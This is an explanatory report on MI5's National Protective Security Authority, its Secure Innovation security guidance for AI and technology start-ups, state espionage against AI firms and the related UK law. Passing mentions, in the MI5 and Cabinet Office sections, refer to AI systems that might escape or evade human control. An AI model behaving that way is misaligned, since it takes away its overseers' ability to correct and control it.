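# The UK's National Protective Security Authority and its security guidance for AI companies

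## What is the NPSA, and how did it come to advise technology companies?

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) is the part of MI5, the United Kingdom's domestic security service, that advises organisations on how to protect their people, premises and information. It began work in March 2023, replacing the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), which dealt mainly with power stations, banks and other essential services. The NPSA kept that work and extended it to universities and technology companies, including AI developers. The guidance most relevant to AI developers is Secure Innovation, a campaign for young technology companies and their investors, which the NPSA runs with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

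Protective security means measures that guard people, premises, information and technology against deliberate harm or theft. The NPSA's guidance ranges from drones and explosives to sabotage and intellectual property. Personnel security is the branch that deals with people who already have legitimate access. An employer screens them before hiring and keeps up some supervision afterwards, because any of them could become an insider, meaning a person who misuses that access. A state threat is hostile activity short of war, such as spying, theft of technology or sabotage, by a foreign government or those acting for it. A national technical authority is the body the UK government designates as its source of expert advice on one kind of security. "Authority" here refers to expertise, and the title gives the body no power to issue orders.

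### From critical infrastructure to start-ups

MI5 was giving this kind of advice long before the work had a public name. Mark Rowe, writing in the trade magazine *Professional Security*, recalls that the security services surveyed government buildings in the 1960s, and that they vetted people and issued badges before the investiture of the Prince of Wales in 1969. The modern series of bodies began in 1999, when the government set up the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre to reduce the risk of electronic attack on critical infrastructure. A second body, the National Security Advice Centre, was part of MI5 and advised government departments and important businesses. It is usually dated to 1999 too, but that is doubtful because Hansard's *Security Services* records that the Home Secretary, David Blunkett, told Parliament in May 2004 that MI5 had "recently" expanded its protective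 work into the new centre.

On 1 February 2007 the two merged to form CPNI, which gave companies a single source of advice on physical, personnel and information security. In 2016 the government moved the cyber part of this work to the new NCSC, which the Queen formally opened in February 2017, according to Hannigan (2019), who was director of GCHQ when the NCSC was created. CPNI kept physical and personnel security. The UK has divided the work this way ever since, which is why advice to technology companies now comes from two agencies under joint branding.

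The government announced the NPSA on 13 March 2023 as part of the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its 2021 review of foreign, defence and security policy. According to the NPSA's own history, CPNI had concentrated on terrorism against infrastructure, but the country's advantage in science and technology is now as much at risk from theft by foreign states as infrastructure is from terrorist attack. A state that wants a new technology targets the place where people are inventing it, which is often a university department or a small company that has never thought about espionage. Tom Tugendhat, then security minister, made the same case in the Home Office's *National Protective Security Authority begins work* (2023), describing science, technology and academia as being "as much on the front lines of national security" as critical infrastructure.

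The new remit also covered work CPNI was already doing. *New Authority established to provide protective Security Advice*, a question-and-answer article for practitioners from The Security Institute, explains that CPNI had increasingly needed to deal with emerging technology and academia. Several of its answers repeat the NPSA's own wording, so it is better read as the government's case than as an independent endorsement. When the NPSA was established, Secure Innovation and the idea of MI5 advising start-ups were both nearly two years old.

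It is hard to tell how far the NPSA's focus has actually shifted. At its launch, the NPSA aimed to reach ten times more "customers" by 2025. Its website still listed that target in July 2026 but gave no starting number, so outsiders can't tell whether the NPSA met it. NPSA's *Contact Us* page, last updated in January 2025, still lists the "core customers" as critical infrastructure, government and other high-risk, sensitive sectors. Its infrastructure sectors include data centres, where companies train and run AI models, but not AI development. A government department can classify a particular system as critical if its loss would seriously damage essential services or national security, but a young AI company is probably part of the NPSA's wider public rather than its core.

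### Who does what, and to whom the NPSA answers

The UK has three national technical authorities for security. The NPSA covers physical and personnel security, and the NCSC covers cyber security. The third, the UK National Authority for Counter-Eavesdropping (UK NACE), is part of FCDO Services, an agency of the Foreign Office. It handles what officials call technical security, which includes finding hidden microphones, inspecting sensitive rooms and advising on how to construct buildings that resist bugging. FCDO Services' *UK NACE* lists the authority's clients as the government, the armed forces, law enforcement, critical infrastructure and friendly foreign governments, so an ordinary technology company is unlikely to deal with it.

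The police have a separate office for terrorism, the National Counter Terrorism Security Office (NaCTSO). According to the NPSA, it works through about 190 advisers in local forces and deals with crowded places, hazardous sites, infrastructure and personal security. A company worried about a foreign state copying its source code would look to the NPSA and the NCSC, and would usually need both. For example, if a departing engineer copied files to a personal drive, the company would face a cyber question (did the network allow it?) and a personnel question (had anybody noticed that the engineer was in debt, or had made a generous new friend on a networking site?). When the NPSA started, MI5 acknowledged that the NCSC would remain the lead on cyber security, according to The Record's *UK launches new agency to tackle state-sponsored threats to business*.

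Open Rights Group's *National Protective Security Agency* notes that the NPSA answers to the Director General of MI5 and operates under the Security Service Act 1989. It works under the statutory authority of the Home Secretary. The NPSA has no press office and sends journalists to the Home Office. It is also outside the Freedom of Information Act, so researchers cannot compel it to disclose how many AI companies it has advised, or with what result.

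This was the main worry of Rowe, whose article is the fullest early expression of doubt within the security trade. He wrote that "national infrastructure" had at least suggested pylons, motorways and banks, while "national" on its own could mean any walk of life. He was uneasy about a secret body gaining power over ordinary businesses, though he had found the staff able and pleasant and accepted that some secrecy was necessary. A security manager who disagrees with the Security Industry Authority, which licenses guards, can find out who its directors are and write to them or to an MP, but nobody outside the NPSA knows who runs it. Rowe also argued that the public could not take MI5's competence on trust, since the inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing had found that MI5 missed a significant opportunity to act.

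Tugendhat, the minister, was talking about who is under threat, and Rowe, the journalist, about who can hold the NPSA to account, so both can be right. Rowe's greatest fear, that the NPSA might end up enforcing the planned duty on venues to prepare for terrorist attacks, did not come true. Parliament gave that job to the Security Industry Authority in the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025. The NPSA remained a source of advice that a business can "shrug off" when money is tight, a role Rowe had been content for it to have.

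### The binding rules around the advice

A technology company therefore breaks no law by ignoring the NPSA, but several laws with the same purpose are compulsory.

Of these, founders are most likely to encounter investment screening. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer, whether British or foreign, must notify the government and wait for approval before taking a large stake in a company active in any of 17 sensitive areas. AI is one of these areas and has its own schedule in the regulations. According to Mondaq's *UK National Security and Investment Act Reforms*, the duty arises when a holding of shares or votes passes 25% or 50%, or reaches 75%. A deal completed without approval is void, and the buyer may face civil and criminal penalties.

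The AI schedule is broad enough to cover a business that only uses AI. In *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), the UK government's response to a consultation on the rules, ministers promised to narrow the schedule to companies that create or modify AI systems, which would exclude firms that use AI under licence. The change needs secondary legislation, which the government said in March 2026 it intended to lay later that year. The 2022 definitions apply until the change takes effect. Both versions cover companies that build models.

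In practice the screening stops few deals. The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) reports that 95.6% of reviewed notifications were cleared without further action. But the government can undo a completed purchase. In November 2022 it ordered the Chinese-owned firm Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh semiconductor plant, despite Nexperia's protests. Some investments in start-ups also fall below the notification thresholds. A fund that takes a tenth of the shares in an early round does not have to notify anyone, though ministers may still call in the deal if it gives the fund material influence over the company. If it doesn't, the founders have to judge the investor for themselves.

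Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends listed military or dual-use items (those with both civilian and military applications) abroad. The lists cover software and technical know-how as well as hardware, so an email can count as an export. The controls can also affect a company's finances. According to Computer Weekly's *UK launches cyber guidance package for tech startups*, the Secure Innovation material for investors warns that another investor's exposure to export controls or sanctions could hinder a later funding round or the sale of the company.

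The newest of these laws is aimed at the thief. Section 2 of the National Security Act 2023, under the heading *Obtaining or disclosing trade secrets*, makes it a crime to obtain, copy, record, keep or disclose a trade secret without authority, where the person knows or ought to know that they have no authority and where a further test, the "foreign power condition", links the act to a foreign state. The maximum sentence is 14 years. A trade secret, for this purpose, is information that

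- people with expertise in the field do not generally know or have available to them;
- has actual or potential industrial, economic or commercial value, which wider knowledge of it could be expected to damage; and
- could reasonably be expected to be subject to measures that keep it from becoming known, whether or not anybody has actually taken such measures.

Before this, no offence dealt specifically with foreign states acquiring trade secrets, according to the UK government's factsheet *New espionage offences*. It gives the example of an employee who passes a closely held AI technique to someone they know is working for a foreign power. The definition also seems to cover a company's model weights, unless the developer has released them for anyone to download. Weights are the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Theft committed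 wholly abroad is an offence only if a UK person or company possesses or controls the secret. Every prosecution needs the consent of the Attorney General or, in Northern Ireland, the Advocate General.

Under the last words of the definition, the criminal law protects even a company that took no precautions, and the Act does not require it to take any. Investment screening and export control do not set a security standard for an AI developer's offices, staff or model weights either. The NPSA's voluntary advice is most of what the state offers on those matters.

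That may change slightly. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a hostile opinion piece, reads the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise those that refuse. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published a week before the amendment, gave the aims as protecting essential services from AI-related risks, including systems that escape human control, and learning from incidents and near misses. These aims are different from keeping a developer's technology out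 of foreign hands.

### Secure Innovation, 2021 to 2024

CPNI and the NCSC launched Secure Innovation on 12 May 2021 at CYBERUK, the NCSC's conference. They had consulted emerging-technology companies while writing it, and addressed it to founders and chief executives on the assumption that a start-up has no head of security. They promoted it largely on commercial grounds. In the NCSC's announcement, *British tech startups offered help to keep innovations secure*, its technical director, Ian Levy, called good security "a sound investment" that would make a company more attractive to investors. CPNI's director, unnamed in the announcement, pointed to the nearly £11 billion of venture capital that British start-ups and growing companies had raised in 2020. The director also explained that two agencies were involved because careful cyber security is of little use if physical weaknesses or the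 company's own people undo it.

In October 2023 the heads of the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, held an unprecedented joint summit to warn technology companies about theft by foreign states. They announced five shared principles, which amount to knowing the threats and then securing the business environment, products, partnerships and growth. On 28 October 2024 the five countries adopted Secure Innovation, until then a purely British scheme, and each issued its own regional version. The NCSC's *Five Eyes launch shared security advice campaign for tech startups* presents consistency as the benefit, and consistent advice is useful to an AI company with engineers in London and investors in California.

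The warnings had become more direct. The 2021 announcement referred to hostile states without naming any, but in 2024 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, named China as an adversary working hard to steal start-ups' intellectual property.

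## What is known about state threats to AI companies?

Most of what the public knows about state threats to AI companies comes from MI5, which has argued since 2022 that foreign states, China above all, want the know-how of British AI developers. MI5 has published supporting figures, but none of them measure thefts from AI companies. Evidence specific to AI is more limited and mostly American. It consists mainly of the conviction of a former Google engineer and an accusation by US agencies that six Chinese firms trained their models on the outputs of American models.

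### MI5's public case

McCallum first made the case at length on 6 July 2022, when he and Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, spoke to business and academic leaders at MI5's headquarters. The heads of the two services had never shared a public platform before. According to the text published by MI5 (2022), McCallum told the audience that most of what the Chinese Communist Party wanted belonged to them, not to MI5. He said that anyone working in "cutting-edge tech, AI, advanced research or product development" probably had know-how that the Party wanted, and that a company trying to enter the Chinese market could expect even more attention. He distinguished the Party from the Chinese people and did not ask anyone to cut ties with China.

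He also said that MI5 had more than doubled its effort against Chinese activity and was running seven times as many investigations as in 2018. A service that assigns more people to a problem will open more cases, so some of that rise must reflect MI5's own decisions. The same caution applies to most of the later figures.

In October 2023, at the Five Eyes summit in California that produced the five shared principles, McCallum told the BBC that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in the UK. City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk* describes them as people the agents contacted online. Mining Technology's *Over 20,000 UK businesses at risk of Chinese espionage, warns MI5 chief* refers to them as businesses in its headline and "people and businesses" in its text. City AM is probably right, since spies send messages to individuals. Either way, the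 figure is a count of approaches and does not show how many of the 20,000 replied, gave anything away or worked in technology.

McCallum gave a second figure at the summit that is more relevant to technology companies. MI5 had seen more than 20 Chinese firms try to obtain sensitive technology developed at British companies and universities, according to *Chinese Espionage in Britain of ‘Epic Scale,’ MI5 Head Warns*, an article in the religious magazine The Trumpet. The figure counts firms that made attempts in any field of technology, whether or not they succeeded. The warning that tens of thousands of British businesses were at risk was an estimate of how many might be exposed.

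In October 2025 McCallum reported that the number of people MI5 was investigating for state threat activity had risen 35% in a year. The published speech (MI5, 2025) gives no starting number. It describes a broad category that includes spying on Parliament, universities and infrastructure, as well as surveillance, sabotage, arson and physical violence. The total therefore includes both a man hired online by Russian intelligence to burn down a warehouse and an intelligence officer trying to obtain source code.

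The most recent figure is from 13 October 2026, when McCallum said, "Over the last decade, our state threats caseload has quadrupled" (CNN, *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats*, 2026). He added that MI5 now puts more resources into state threats than it did during the Cold War. Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, reports a fourfold increase in the threats themselves, which is a stronger claim than McCallum's. MI5's caseload depends on the amount of hostile activity, the number of investigators and what the law lets them pursue, all of which have probably grown since 2016. The caseload covers Russia and Iran as well as China. McCallum called Russia, whose recent operations have tended towards sabotage, "aggressor number one".

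### How states acquire technology

MI5's descriptions of methods are more useful to a company than its totals because they include specific cases. But none of the cases in the 2022 speech involves an AI company. Most come from aviation and engineering, and they are relevant to AI only if a state would use the same methods on a newer target.

In covert theft, an intelligence service identifies who holds the information it wants, finds someone who can copy it, and hides who the information is for. In late 2021 a US court convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets from the American aviation industry. According to MI5, Xu belonged to an MSS network that was also active in Europe, and MI5 worked with the network's British targets until the FBI could act.

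**Online approaches** usually begin with a flattering message on a professional networking site. In one case from the 2022 speech, a British aviation expert received an attractive job offer after what looked like a normal recruitment process. He travelled to China twice, and his hosts wined and dined him before they asked for, and paid for, detailed technical information on military aircraft. Chinese intelligence officers ran the "company". McCallum quoted MI5 advice from 1990 that describes the same pattern, in which a patient officer builds up a sense of obligation until the target finds it hard to refuse a favour. The internet has made the first step very easy. In June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies warned that Chinese spies were aggressively using job platforms to recruit people with access to sensitive information, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI*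 (2026). AI engineers receive plenty of genuine offers from strangers, which makes a false one harder to spot.

A **recruited insider** stays in the job and keeps supplying material. The clearest recent British warning concerns politics. The UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK* records that in November 2025 MI5 alerted MPs, peers and parliamentary staff that Chinese intelligence officers were trying to recruit people with access. The officers posed as headhunters or companies. An insider in a technology company has an advantage over a hacker, because copying files may be part of the job.

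**Investment and joint ventures.** A buyer or partner can obtain technology openly, by contract, and then leave. McCallum's example was Smith's Harlow, a British precision engineering firm that agreed in 2017 to three technology transfers with a Chinese company, Futures Aerospace. Futures paid £3 million for the first, which covered quality control procedures and training courses. It abandoned the deal after Smith's Harlow had shared more of its intellectual property, and the British firm went into administration in 2020. The lost deal may not fully explain the failure, since 2020 was also a terrible year for aerospace suppliers. An AI start-up could lose technology even earlier, if a prospective investor asks to inspect its code before investing. McCallum said in 2022 that the new investment screening was already producing a steady flow of cases that touched critical national interests,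 in fields including data and AI.

**Research collaboration.** MI5's most specific public claim about AI concerns universities. On 30 September 2026 it issued an Espionage Alert about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), which it said exists mainly to fund academic research that improves the MSS's technical ability to spy. More than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to CGTRI-funded projects on subjects including AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding a message inside an ordinary file or object). That figure covers all of these subjects, not only AI, and most of the academics had probably done nothing knowingly wrong. MI5 accepts in the alert that many worked in good faith, and *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026) notes that some may not have known CGTRI was paying.

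That can happen because the money may pass through a Chinese university before it reaches a joint project, so the British academic deals with a fellow researcher and doesn't see the funder. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) reports that the UK has no national database of international research collaborations, and that it is very hard to trace who ultimately funds an overseas partner. Section 3 of the National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to do something likely to give material help to a foreign intelligence service, where the person knows this or ought reasonably to know it. Now that MI5 has published the link, an academic who keeps working on CGTRI projects will struggle to plead ignorance. An AI company that sponsors university research, or shares staff with a department, could have the same hidden partner.

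In a **cyber intrusion**, an attacker gets into a network, often through a stolen password or an unpatched flaw, finds the valuable files and copies them out. Private firms can supply the tools or the labour. In August 2025 the UK and twelve other countries accused three Chinese technology companies of enabling a campaign of this kind, according to the NCSC's *UK allies expose China tech companies enabling cyber campaign* (2025). RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a lecture by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, who said that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that states were linked to about 75% of them. That count largely excludes AI developers, though it may include the data centres they rent.

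Sabotage is also a danger. In September 2026, prosecutors charged a man with preparing to sabotage a drone factory in Swindon, and in July 2025 a court convicted five men of setting fire to an East London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Neither target was an AI company, but an AI company that sells to the armed forces or helps Ukraine could be targeted in the same way.

### Evidence from AI companies

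The best-documented theft of AI technology happened at Google. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software in the data centres where Google trains large AI models. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding copied material from Google files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection. While still employed at Google, he had secretly become involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he founded. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

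The espionage counts required the jury to find that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state, or knew that he would. The case therefore strongly supports part of MI5's argument, because an AI company held secrets worth stealing and an employee with ordinary access got them out. It fits less well with the picture of a patient intelligence officer cultivating a target. Ding had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, and he looks more like an entrepreneur who expected the state to reward him. Training staff only to recognise suspicious strangers online would not have caught him.

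Britain has no comparable public case involving an AI developer. The Alan Turing Institute's *Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem* (2025) warns that hostile states threaten British AI research, but it focuses on academia and is relevant to companies mainly through the people and projects they share with universities. The shortage of cases is weak evidence that little is happening, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed, and a company that discovers one has commercial reasons not to disclose it.

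AI companies also face distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It can do this through ordinary customer accounts, without breaking into anything or obtaining the stronger model's weights. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

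According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models, so the dispute is mostly about permission and scale. Reuters also cites an unnamed US official who said Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. It is also debatable whether distillation counts as a state threat, because an AI company has a commercial motive to distil a rival's model even without government direction.

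China rejects the British accusations. Its London embassy called the CGTRI alert "imaginary and purely fabricated" and the June warning about job platforms "entirely fabricated". Outsiders can't test these denials, which are too general, or MI5's alerts, which rest on secret intelligence. The court verdicts against Xu and Ding are better evidence. They establish that Chinese intelligence has stolen industrial secrets and that someone has stolen AI secrets for China's benefit. How often this happens to British AI companies is unknown.

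### Threats made with AI

Much of what McCallum said about AI in October 2026 concerned the separate problem of how hostile people might use the technology. He said AI was "supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders" and producing propaganda tailored to individuals, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). MI5 had caught would-be attackers using AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods. The misuse that worried him most, help with biological weapons, had not yet happened. He also described AI as a risk in itself, as he had a year earlier when he spoke of autonomous systems that might evade human control.

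The AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), which McCallum announced in the same speech, mainly concerns this second problem. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a body inside MI5 that draws on experts from the NCSC, the National Crime Agency and the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It is MI5's third centre of this kind, after those for terrorism and state threats. Its job is to "separate the bluster from the realities" and give ministers and officials one agreed assessment where departments might otherwise offer competing ones. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), Farah Pandith, a specialist in extremism, welcomed the centre as a response to extremists' use of AI. She gave the example of a fake news anchor generated by supporters of Islamic State.

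AITAC serves the government, but its work can overlap with the protection of AI companies. If a security failure at one company let a state copy a model's weights, the state could remove the developer's safeguards and use the model for cyber attacks, a threat that AITAC would then have to assess.

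## What does Secure Innovation tell a company to do, and do companies do it?

Secure Innovation advises a young technology company to work out what it could not survive losing and to protect that first, using locks, staff checks, computer settings and contract terms. Most of the advice is sensible and costs little to follow. Little is known about how many companies follow it, because the government has published only two survey figures, without describing the survey, and some feedback from companies that volunteered for a security inspection.

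### The company booklet

The main document is NPSA's *Secure Innovation*, a booklet of fewer than 40 pages for founders. Its five parts match the Five Eyes principles.

The booklet's one-page section on threats lists states, competitors and criminals. According to the page, a state might steal a company's technology to catch up technologically, to strengthen its armed forces, or to control and repress its own population. A start-up may also lose customers if its software turns up in a surveillance system used for repression abroad. The page names no country, but all five of the booklet's case studies involve Russian or Chinese companies, officials or citizens.

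The part on the company's environment has the most practical detail. The NPSA wants a board member, usually a founder in a start-up, to be responsible for security from the start, so that the company considers security when it makes business decisions. The company should then identify its critical assets, which are the people, knowledge, equipment and other things it could not survive or succeed without. It should protect each one with a barrier, such as a swipe-card door or tight limits on administrator rights, and give access only to people who need the asset and whom it trusts to handle it. It should also keep backups of critical data in a different place and off the main network, so that one fire or ransomware attack can't destroy every copy.

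The advice on computers is basic. A company should turn on its firewall and antivirus software, replace default passwords, install updates, and require a second proof of identity for important accounts. It should also be able to lock or wipe a stolen phone. A company in a shared office should identify where the network it controls ends and protect that boundary. Staff who regularly use public Wi-Fi should consider a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts their traffic.

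Two of the case studies show why the booklet combines physical, personnel and cyber measures. In 2020 criminals tried to pay a Tesla employee to install malicious software at one of the company's factories so they could steal data and demand a ransom. The cyber attack depended on an employee with physical access to the building, and it failed because the employee reported the offer. In the other case, an employee of a US agrochemical company allegedly spent two years talking to Chinese officials about jobs and travelled to China for interviews. After resigning, he copied company files to a memory card and bought a one-way ticket, but US officials stopped him before he boarded. In most companies a manager would know about the travel and the resignation, and the IT staff about the copying, so nobody would see the whole pattern unless they talked to each other. The NPSA argues that strong monitoring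 could have flagged him, though such a pattern is easier to recognise afterwards because many honest employees also travel, download files and resign.

The part on products gives little detail. It recommends designing security in from the start and shipping products with safe settings already switched on. It also recommends that a company know what intellectual property it needs to protect, how to protect it, which countries' laws apply and how the company will manage it. A software developer would need the longer NCSC guidance that the booklet links to.

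Secure Innovation tells founders considering a partnership to ask why they are collaborating, with whom, what they will share and how the contract protects it. They should decide their red lines before negotiating. The NPSA adds that an early choice of partner can put off later ones. Its example is Smith's Harlow, the engineering firm in the abandoned Chinese deal, which also lost its licence to make military equipment for Western powers because of that link.

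The last part, on growth, starts from the point at which a founder no longer knows everyone personally. The company assesses which roles can reach its critical assets and screens people in those roles more thoroughly, including temporary and contract workers. Checks can cover identity, the right to work, employment and education history, references, finances, criminal records and what is publicly available online. Screening catches only what is already there to find, as the case of Sinovel illustrates. This Chinese wind turbine maker recruited an employee of a US company to copy the source code of its turbine control system, and the US company lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs. The employee already worked there when Sinovel approached him, so a check at hiring could easily have missed him. (The booklet dates Sinovel's conviction to 2011, but the Reuters report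 it cites is from January 2018.)

For that reason, the NPSA also recommends training staff in security from their first day, giving them a routine way to report worries without being blamed, and watching for uncharacteristic behaviour, such as a change in working hours or a decline in performance. It suggests responding supportively, since the cause is often a conflict at work or another ordinary problem.

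The booklet advises companies to consider whether a trip brings additional risks and to take "appropriate steps", but it doesn't specify the steps. Its advice on foreign markets is more specific. A company should find out whether a product or technical knowledge needs an export licence, and whether local law lets the government read data that the company stores in the country or sends through it.

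Finally, the company should assume that somebody will eventually get in. Its incident plan should cover whom to call (the web host, IT support, the insurer), who takes critical decisions, how to record what happened, and how to learn from it. The company must also report some breaches to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

### An invented example

To decide what to do first under the booklet's method, a company states its goals, identifies the critical assets they depend on, lists the threats to those assets, estimates how likely and damaging each threat is, and then adopts measures that bring the risk down to an acceptable level. The company below and all the judgements about it are invented.

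Twenty people in a shared office in Leeds train an AI model that finds faults in power lines from drone footage. They rent computing power from a cloud provider. A contractor abroad, who has never visited the office, maintains the code that prepares the training data. An overseas fund has offered £3 million for 15% of the company and wants to inspect the code before signing.

The founders' goals for the year are to close the funding round and win a contract with an electricity network operator. They list everything the company has and strike out whatever they could replace within a month, such as laptops, desks and the website. That leaves the training code, the model's weights, the customers' footage, and two engineers who know how to retrain the model.

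The founders can take a checklist of threats from *Five Principles to Secure Innovation*, the version of the guidance from New Zealand's security service, NZSIS. It lists seven routes to a company's technology: insiders, cyber attack, physical access, international travel, investment, overseas jurisdictions and the supply chain. The founders have no foreign trips planned, so they set travel aside. The table gives their view of the other six.

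| Threat | Likelihood and consequence | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen password to enter the cloud account | Likely; could expose code, weights and footage at once | Second proof of identity at login; two administrators instead of nine; alerts for large downloads; a separate backup |
| The contractor copies the code, or someone takes over the contractor's laptop | Possible; serious | The same screening as for an employee; access only to the data-preparation code; a company laptop; access ends with the contract |
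| Local law lets a foreign government read data on the contractor's machine | Unlikely; would breach customers' trust | Footage stays on UK servers; the contractor works on sample data |
| Another tenant reaches the office network or an unlocked screen | Possible; moderate, since the office holds few files | The company's own firewall; a VPN; a room with a lock |
| A false recruiter cultivates one of the two engineers | Possible; serious | A briefing on such approaches; an easy way to report them; written notes so that a third person can retrain the model |
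| The fund learns how the model works and withdraws | Hard to judge; could be fatal | Background checks; a demonstration before any code; supervised inspection after both sides sign terms; no copy of the weights |

The founders deal with the cloud account first, because the most likely threat is also the easiest to reduce and most of the work takes an afternoon. The fund is harder to deal with, because a 15% stake is too small to trigger compulsory investment screening. If the fund names its managers but won't identify its largest backer, the refusal proves little, since legitimate funds often keep backers confidential. The founders might still withhold the source code until they know whose money it is, and ask the electricity company whether it would object to the fund as a shareholder.

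If the fund withdraws, the company may run short of money. The booklet has no scale for scoring likelihood and no rule about when to turn down an investor, so the founders must decide for themselves what level of risk is "acceptable". But following the sequence makes them compare the risk of taking the investment with the risk of going without it, and they do this before anyone has copied the code.

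### Investors and the shorter tools

The separate booklet for investors turns much of the same advice into questions to ask a start-up before and after investing. The NPSA suggests asking whether the board discusses security, whether the company has identified its most valuable assets, and whether it has tested its incident plan. It also advises investors to vet each other, checking their reputation, the source of their funds, the laws they are subject to, any unexpected political or military ties, and whether another country has put them on a list of restricted organisations. This may be the campaign's best chance of changing behaviour, because a founder who ignores official advice will usually answer a prospective investor's questions.

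The investor booklet also describes a case in which Xu Yanjun, the convicted Chinese intelligence officer, allegedly paid an engineer $3,500 plus expenses to speak at a Chinese university. He then asked about the composite materials the engineer's company used and requested a directory map of the company. A company that asks staff about foreign speaking invitations might notice such an approach at the invitation stage.

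A disclaimer at the back describes the booklet as general guidance that readers should not rely on, and the two agencies accept no liability for errors. Such wording is common in official advice, but it means that an investor who asks every question still has no official assurance that a start-up is safe.

Founders who won't read a booklet can use two shorter tools. One is a quick-start guide, which UKTIN's *Secure Innovation* presents as a way for start-up leaders to take the first steps. The other is the Personalised Action Plan, a free online questionnaire. According to Cyber Exchange's *Secure Innovation Personalised Action Plan*, a company answers 25 questions in five to ten minutes and receives a list of actions suited to its business. The NPSA and NCSC designed it for technology companies of up to 50 people, though anyone can use it. Nobody checks the company's answers, so a founder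 who wrongly believes that the backups work will get a plan based on that mistake.

Other public bodies now direct companies to these tools. *Build a more secure business*, a page of the government's new Economic Security Advisory Service, links to Secure Innovation and its Action Plan. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, includes the Action Plan in its own list of security actions. The list also includes gaining Cyber Essentials, the government-backed certificate of basic cyber security, within six months. ARIA strongly advises background checks on all prospective investors, suppliers and partners. Research teams may be more likely to follow such advice when it comes from their funder than when it comes from MI5.

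### The Security Reviews

In a Security Review, an approved professional examines a company's security in person. The government piloted the scheme in 2023 and launched it in full on 10 July 2025 with up to 500 places, according to the UK government's *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property*. Each review costs £3,000, of which the company pays £500 and the government £2,500.

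A company must have fewer than 250 employees and work in one of the sectors the scheme covers, which include AI. It chooses a reviewer from an approved list, does the Action Plan's preparatory work and arranges a site visit. According to Innovate UK's *Secure Innovation Security Reviews*, from the agency that administers the scheme, the reviewer examines six areas:

- governance of protective security
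- security culture
- risk management
- cyber security
- supply chains and partnerships
- incident management

The reviewers are chartered security professionals, members of a register of security engineers and specialists, or NCSC-assured cyber advisers. All have trained on the scheme's framework and passed a test on it. The reviewer writes a confidential report with recommendations and returns six months later to see what has changed. The company also gets a £300 voucher towards a Cyber Essentials certificate. The voucher is probably a weaker incentive than it was, because on 3 November 2026 the government announced a 75% discount on the certificate for small and medium-sized businesses (DCMS, *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands*, 2026).

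The review has limits that a buyer or investor might miss. The reviewer doesn't try to break into the company's systems, and the £3,000 doesn't pay for any improvements. Innovate UK stresses that the review is not a certification, because nobody tests whether the company has followed the recommendations. It won't issue a logo for the same reason, though companies may say they have had a review.

The scheme is open again. *Funding for Secure Innovation Security Reviews* (2025) gave March 2026 as the end of the first round, and applications for it closed on 31 January 2026. The current round accepts applications until 31 January 2027 and offers over 300 grants to eligible companies in order of application. Innovate UK plans to continue the scheme until 2029 and support up to 1,000 organisations in total. That total may not include the first 500 places, since three years at a little over 300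 grants would come to about 1,000, but Innovate UK doesn't explain the figure. In July 2026, the web page for NPSA's *Secure Innovation* still announced the scheme's launch and its 500 places.

The funders have also changed, at least in name. The Department for Business and Trade and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology originally paid for the scheme with the NPSA and the NCSC. Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that in July 2026 the Prime Minister renamed the first the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and divided the second's functions among other departments. The renamed department now funds the reviews with the two security agencies.

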